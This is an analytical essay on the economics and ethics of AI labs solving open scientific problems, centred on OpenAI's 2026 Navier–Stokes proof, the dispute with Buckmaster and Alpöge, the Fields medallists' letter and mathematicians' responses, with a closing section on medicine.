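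Chai Discovery, a startup whose investors include OpenAI, owns no drugs and earns money only by selling access to its protein-design AI. By October 2026, it had signed six large drug companies in nine months. One of them, GSK, first tested Chai's designs in its own laboratory against targets it had chosen, and found working molecules for every target. *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板*, a profile on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that investors valued Chai, which has about 40 employees, at $3.8 billion in July. People in the industry had long believed that selling software to drug companies was a limited business and that the larger profits came from a stake in the drugs. Chai's valuation suggests that investors now think access can be worth a lot, but it doesn't show that Chai is profitable.

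Isomorphic Labs sells its research to partners and also develops its own drugs. It must pay for the trials of its own drugs and bear the losses when they fail. General AI labs may also face disputes over who owns the results. *AI Meets The Lab* (2026), an article by the law firm Jones Day, warns that traditional partnership agreements were not written for AI platforms and leave unclear how to divide the intellectual property.

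Theorems are much harder to sell than drugs. Patents generally don't cover theorems, and anyone can use a proof once it is public. A lab could keep a useful result secret, but then it would get no publicity.

### What the chips could have earned

Friar's figures give another estimate of what a lab gives up when it uses chips on a theorem. In 2025 OpenAI had an annual revenue rate of more than $20 billion. If half of its roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents served customers, each of those chips brought in about $2.70 an hour, or $19 million a month for 10,000 chips.

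The estimate from Anthropic's figures for early 2026 was much higher, at $75 million to $150 million. OpenAI's many free users lower its average. Sacra explains that OpenAI also counts only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, while Anthropic counts everything customers pay through its cloud partners. OpenAI's lower figure therefore doesn't prove that it uses its chips badly.

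The $15 million estimate for the September run uses customer prices, so it is also roughly what OpenAI could have earned by selling the same output. That is about five hours of its second-quarter revenue.

Friar is convinced that more compute would have brought faster growth, because revenue and compute each grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if OpenAI had bought more chips because it expected more customers. She also writes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of demand. A lab that does its mathematics in those periods would lose almost no sales.

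Anthropic has less freedom to hold chips back from work that earns revenue. Most of its revenue comes from customers' usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It expected to owe SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $4.2 million an hour, regardless of how Anthropic uses the chips.

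In February 2026 Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which he said Anthropic's safety work made even harder to bear. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold each year. That requires growth of about 21% every month. Amodei was talking about safety and survival, but the same pressure applies to any project that brings in no money.

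A lab that fears losing to its rivals also has reason to favour improving its own models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Managers who believe that will want a very good reason to assign researchers to number theory. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure on safety, but he made no such promise about unprofitable science.

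### Which problems repay a lab

Suppose a solution is worth V in total to everyone who benefits, costs the lab C, and returns a share f of its value to the lab. The project is worth doing for society if V is greater than C, but it repays the lab only if f × V is greater than C. For a problem in the lab's own data centres, f is close to 1 because the lab pays for the wasted computing. That is why AlphaEvolve's work on Google's servers was a good investment. OpenAI's new method for multiplying matrices would be a similar case if it were faster in practice.

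A list of problems with checkable answers can be worth running even when f is almost zero, because the run costs little and also measures the model. After that, the lab gains little from polishing one more obscure proof. Solving a famous problem may bring publicity worth millions, but only to the lab that solves it first, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published anything that shows whether the publicity covered the cost. In drug development, labs get their safest return from selling access to their models, which leaves the choice of disease to companies that need to sell the drug.

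Much valuable work brings a lab almost nothing. If a lab's model proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would benefit from a readable account of the proof, but the lab would already have the publicity from announcing it. A treatment for a disease whose patients can't afford to pay would do far more good and still bring the lab little. A careful record of failed approaches could save other researchers months, but publishing it would mostly help the lab's competitors.

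Work like this competes with improving the model, and a lab that follows its own interest will improve its model instead. Suppose a project costs $1 million, is worth $20 million to others, and returns 2% of that value to the lab. The lab would get back $400,000 and lose $600,000. If a government or foundation covered that loss, the lab would break even and the public would get far more than it paid for, as long as the chips had no better use that month.

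## What happens to outside researchers when a lab solves their problems

When a lab solves an open problem, the specialists who study it can end up worse off. The lab may overtake someone who was close to an answer, or publish a correct proof that hardly anyone can follow. Some mathematicians therefore object to labs applying their models to open problems, even when this takes only a few hours' worth of a lab's research compute. Their objections became front-page news in September 2026, after OpenAI beat two mathematicians to the Navier–Stokes problem, which they were using OpenAI's products to work on.

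### Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI

Willison recounts that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a breakthrough on August 15, after almost a year of work on the equations of fluid motion in which they made heavy use of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but Buckmaster said that Alpöge did this work in his spare time and that the company had no official part in it.

OpenAI says it started its own effort on September 1 because of a rumour. On September 3 Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumours were probably about him and Alpöge, according to Understanding AI. Buckmaster says the mathematician replied the same day that details would help the two sides avoid competing, and offered computing power. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week. OpenAI's agents finished their proof on September 5.

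Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing a rumour. OpenAI doesn't mention the September 3 email in its published account. The email matters because it gave at least one person at the company reason to think that the competitor was a professor with a collaborator, not Anthropic.

The two sides also describe their talks on September 6 differently. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time as the pair and recognise their priority in a joint announcement, because it still believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, offered to let him write the paper on the Navier–Stokes result as long as it credited OpenAI's model and Alpöge was not a co-author. Buckmaster refused. He and Alpöge posted rough drafts of three papers, totalling about 245 pages, the night before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI has since recognised that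 they were the first to solve the version of the Euler problem in which an outside force pushes the fluid.

The most serious question is whether OpenAI used the pair's private data. They had been putting all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before the pair published it. It said de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" this. At first Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and wasn't accusing anyone. He was more suspicious two weeks later in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), where he cited "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" knew more than they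 let on, and added that "they" could mean the agents.

Much of that suspicion comes from how similar the two approaches are. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a smooth outside force to make the fluid's motion break down, a route that Buckmaster thought almost nobody else was taking, and OpenAI's proof also relies on such a force. But OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that the solution uses a strategy close to one from Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the idea there.

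That explanation could hold with or without a leak. OpenAI's training records might show whether the pair's drafts were in the data. Even if they were, it would be hard to tell whether the drafts made any difference.

Researchers have to decide what to type into a chatbot before they have an answer. Willison now asks how likely it is that his work on a famous problem would help a later model solve it for someone else. Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist, had the same worry about Claude and his enzymes. If specialists stop trusting the labs with unpublished ideas, they will use the models only on problems they care less about, and indirect application will suffer too.

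Understanding AI argues that even if OpenAI saw nothing private, it broke a norm of academic mathematics against racing to finish first after hearing of a colleague's promising early results. Rumours used to be less dangerous because a rival would usually have needed months to catch up, whereas OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours. If a mathematician takes six weeks to write up a result properly, a leak at almost any point in that period now gives a lab enough time to finish first. To guard against this, the mathematician can keep the work secret or publish it in a hurry. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI had forced him to rush, and that he still wasn't happy with how his papers read.

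Younger researchers have more to lose. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* retells an incident from Terence Tao. A young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated". If she had been a week or two slower, she might have had nothing new to publish.

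### The Fields medallists' letter

On September 11, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, James Maynard and Martin Hairer, published a joint letter. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) gives the full text and regrets that the group had no time to consult more widely. Five days later the letter had more than 7,200 signatures.

The medallists argue that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Companies use problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians want understanding, and solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. Solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, so a solution was good evidence that the field had learned something. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof for years, until a student could read it in a textbook. If a company can get the answer without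 anyone learning the ideas, the solution is no longer evidence of understanding.

The signatories also object to rushed announcements, which leave no time to write up the results properly or cite earlier work. They say they often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills. They fear that companies producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

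The letter contains no specific demands. It doesn't call for labs to stop working on open problems, and it acknowledges that AI could speed up real mathematical study. It supports a lab's decision to hold back from a race for a famous result, but it gives little guidance about a slower project with a careful write-up.

### How a correct proof can explain so little

The sum of the first few odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 and so on, is always a square. Software can easily check a proof of this. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². Every step is correct, but a reader may still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. The connection is easier to see with n² dots arranged in a square. Adding a row and a column along two sides to make the next larger square takes 2n + 1 dots, which is the next odd number. The picture shows why the sum is always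 a square, and it might prompt someone to try the same thing with cubes.

Lean can confirm that a proof like the first one is correct, but it doesn't help people understand the proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long. Two weeks after it appeared, Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He believed the result and thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

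The answer to this problem was of little use without the ideas behind it. Tao had written a few days before the announcement that an answer would not radically change how anyone models the weather, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience how well their methods work. Buckmaster hopes that deeper insight into the equations will bring new tools for understanding turbulence and the lift on aircraft. Mathematicians now know that the equations can break down, but they still have to extract those tools from the proof.

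In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn explains why people may not want to dig through AI-generated proofs. (Programmers use "technical debt" for the work of cleaning up later what was done hastily.) He finds that models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that going through their proofs can be awful. The community also gives less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one. A lab that solves a problem first takes most of the credit and leaves the least rewarding part of the work to others.

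Cohn doesn't mind when someone else solves a problem he has worked on. He spent many years on one that Maryna Viazovska solved, and her solution won her a Fields Medal. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her proof opened up new lines of work for him and others, and he considers that a clear gain for everyone.

Mathematicians also learn from their failures. When Timothy Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and looked at the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. He didn't find a proof, but he understood such sequences far better when he later met them in class. People learn nothing from an agent's failed attempts unless somebody studies and reports them. In its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI gave the number of tokens its agents had used on all the problems, but didn't describe where the unsuccessful attempts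 got stuck.

### Mathematicians who disagree

Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he objects mainly to the idea that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians want above all to understand, while others want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He belongs to the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong.

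The labs' progress has removed one of Gowers's reasons for his own research. His group in Cambridge tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove theorems without insights from that work, and he writes that the group has had to accept Sutton's bitter lesson. He still finds the question of how people prove theorems interesting. OpenAI has given him free and early access to some of its models but has never paid him.

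Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to seem weaker over time, he writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to take in. He sees a machine's verified proof as one more tool, which specialists can study later if it is worth the effort.

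He is right that nobody checks everything they use, but a mathematician who relies on a colleague's theorem can normally find someone who understands it, and at first nobody understood the Navier–Stokes proof. How much this matters depends on how quickly people can catch up. AI may help them, as it did with the guide to the Riemann proof and the shorter version of that proof's code.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, is annoyed with his fellow mathematicians. He thinks nobody should have expected corporations to share their aims. Universities have long judged postdocs by their publications, so he finds it strange that mathematicians who built a system to reward output now blame machines for producing it. He thinks the medallists should have used the letter to push for different rewards. If departments hired people for explaining machines' proofs well, the work Cohn describes would be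 much more attractive.

Many mathematicians are optimistic about AI in their own research. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia in July. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student who pays $200 a month for Codex, uses it to fill gaps in proofs after choosing the method himself. Others use AI to find techniques in unfamiliar fields. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would help mathematicians "instead of replacing them".

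Deng signed the letter seven weeks later. He could have done so without changing his mind, because the mathematicians in Philadelphia were mostly describing indirect application, in which they choose the problem and use AI on parts of it. Their optimism is a good argument for giving specialists better models, but it doesn't show that they want a lab to finish their problems for them. They also spoke before OpenAI announced either Astra's ten results or the Navier–Stokes proof.

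Some at the congress were already worried. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said that people early in their careers were generally more anxious because they are less established. Models may soon solve the manageable problems that professors give graduate students as training. Governments might also cut funding if they think AI can replace mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the year's medallists, was leaving to join OpenAI's safety team and expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians "very shortly".

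### An advisory group with limits

By September 21, OpenAI's new model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Keeping the answers secret would have been a poor way of showing restraint, because a doctoral student could have spent three years on a problem OpenAI had already solved. But releasing everything at once could overwhelm the people who had to read it.

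OpenAI asked some mathematicians to form an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join. Its nine members include Gowers and Hairer, so the group has both people who signed the medallists' letter and people who refused. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. The members will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, and plan to publish their recommendations. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing its results, and they invited other mathematicians to send in their views.

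In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) answers the suspicion that OpenAI controls the group. The members take no money and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality. He says they want to represent mathematicians' interests as well as they can, and admits that they "may end up doing a terrible job at it".

OpenAI also said that the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue mathematics internally, which is the decision that worries the medallists most. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* that members can comment publicly on OpenAI's effect on mathematics and give the company advice it hasn't asked for.

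OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on October 6, 15 days after announcing the group. The mathematicians advising OpenAI had a say in how it released the results, but they could not slow the work that produced them, because OpenAI refused their request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models.

### Three ways of working

A lab can solve a problem alone, work on it with specialists, or give the specialists tools and money and leave the problem to them.

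| | Lab alone | Lab with specialists | Specialists with the lab's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | The lab | Both | The specialists |
| Who explains the answer | Outsiders, often afterwards | The specialists, as they work | The specialists, as they work |
| What limits the speed | Mostly computing | The specialists' time | The specialists' time and budget |
| Main danger for the field | Unreadable proofs and lost credit | The lab favours a few partners | Private drafts may reach the lab |

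The lab can move fastest alone, and for most obscure problems nobody else may be trying. If it wants to avoid overtaking other researchers, it could ask a few specialists which problems on its list someone is close to solving. This would take little effort, but the specialists would be passing on the sort of information that Buckmaster fears reached OpenAI, so the lab would need a strict rule about who sees their replies.

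Navier–Stokes would have been a good problem for OpenAI and outside mathematicians to work on together. Maynard told NPR that the episode could have been "a wonderful proof-of-concept" of collaboration between people and AI. OpenAI knew about Buckmaster's work two days before its agents finished, and it had a far stronger model than he did. Its rivalry with Anthropic hindered collaboration because Alpöge worked there. Google DeepMind has collaborated with Tao and other mathematicians by applying AlphaEvolve to open problems, though specialists needed many months to learn how to guide the system.

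When specialists use the tools themselves, they keep control of the problem, get the credit, and understand the result from the start. But no mathematics department is likely to spend $6.5 million on a single proof. A lab could let outsiders apply for very large runs, much as astronomers apply for telescope time. The lab would give up the choice of problem and some of the publicity, which is probably why labs have been slow to do this.

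A lab that insists on working alone could still pay specialists to explain its results. The October results fell into 372 families. If a specialist needed three months to write a readable account of each, that would be 93 years of work. At $150,000 a year, it would cost about $14 million, slightly less than the cost of OpenAI's September effort at customer prices. These specialists are scarce and many would rather do their own research, but payment would compensate them for work that now brings them little reward.

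One lab's restraint also achieves little if its competitors carry on. Ten weeks after the medallists' letter, Alpöge, whom OpenAI had overtaken in September, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code, without an ordinary paper. He had supplied a central idea, so at least somebody could explain where the proof came from, but it still left other mathematicians with much the same reading problem.

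### Medicine

The medallists describe a "general threat to intellectual work" that extends to other sciences. Their main argument is much weaker in medicine. A drug that works helps patients whether or not anyone knows why, and doctors used anaesthetics for generations without understanding how they worked. Delay also does more harm in medicine. Holding back the Navier–Stokes proof for a month would not have killed anyone, but people would die if a cure were held back for a month so that specialists could write a better explanation.

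Cohn thinks use and understanding are inseparable, because people who lack understanding often ask the wrong question. His argument still has some force here. Suppose a model finds a molecule that shrinks tumours in a third of patients. A trial can show that the drug works without anyone knowing the mechanism. But doctors who know the mechanism may be able to tell which third will benefit and what to try when the tumour becomes resistant. So a lab should release the molecule at once and help researchers study it afterwards. If a model proves a theorem with no urgent use, the lab can write the explanation before releasing the proof.

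The complaints about credit and private data apply to medicine just as much. Losing four years of work to a lab hurts a biologist as much as a mathematician, and researchers who fear that loss may stop sharing early results that could help patients. Labs also have more reason to cooperate with outsiders in medicine, because OpenAI could prove a theorem without outside mathematicians but can't run a cancer trial without doctors and patients.
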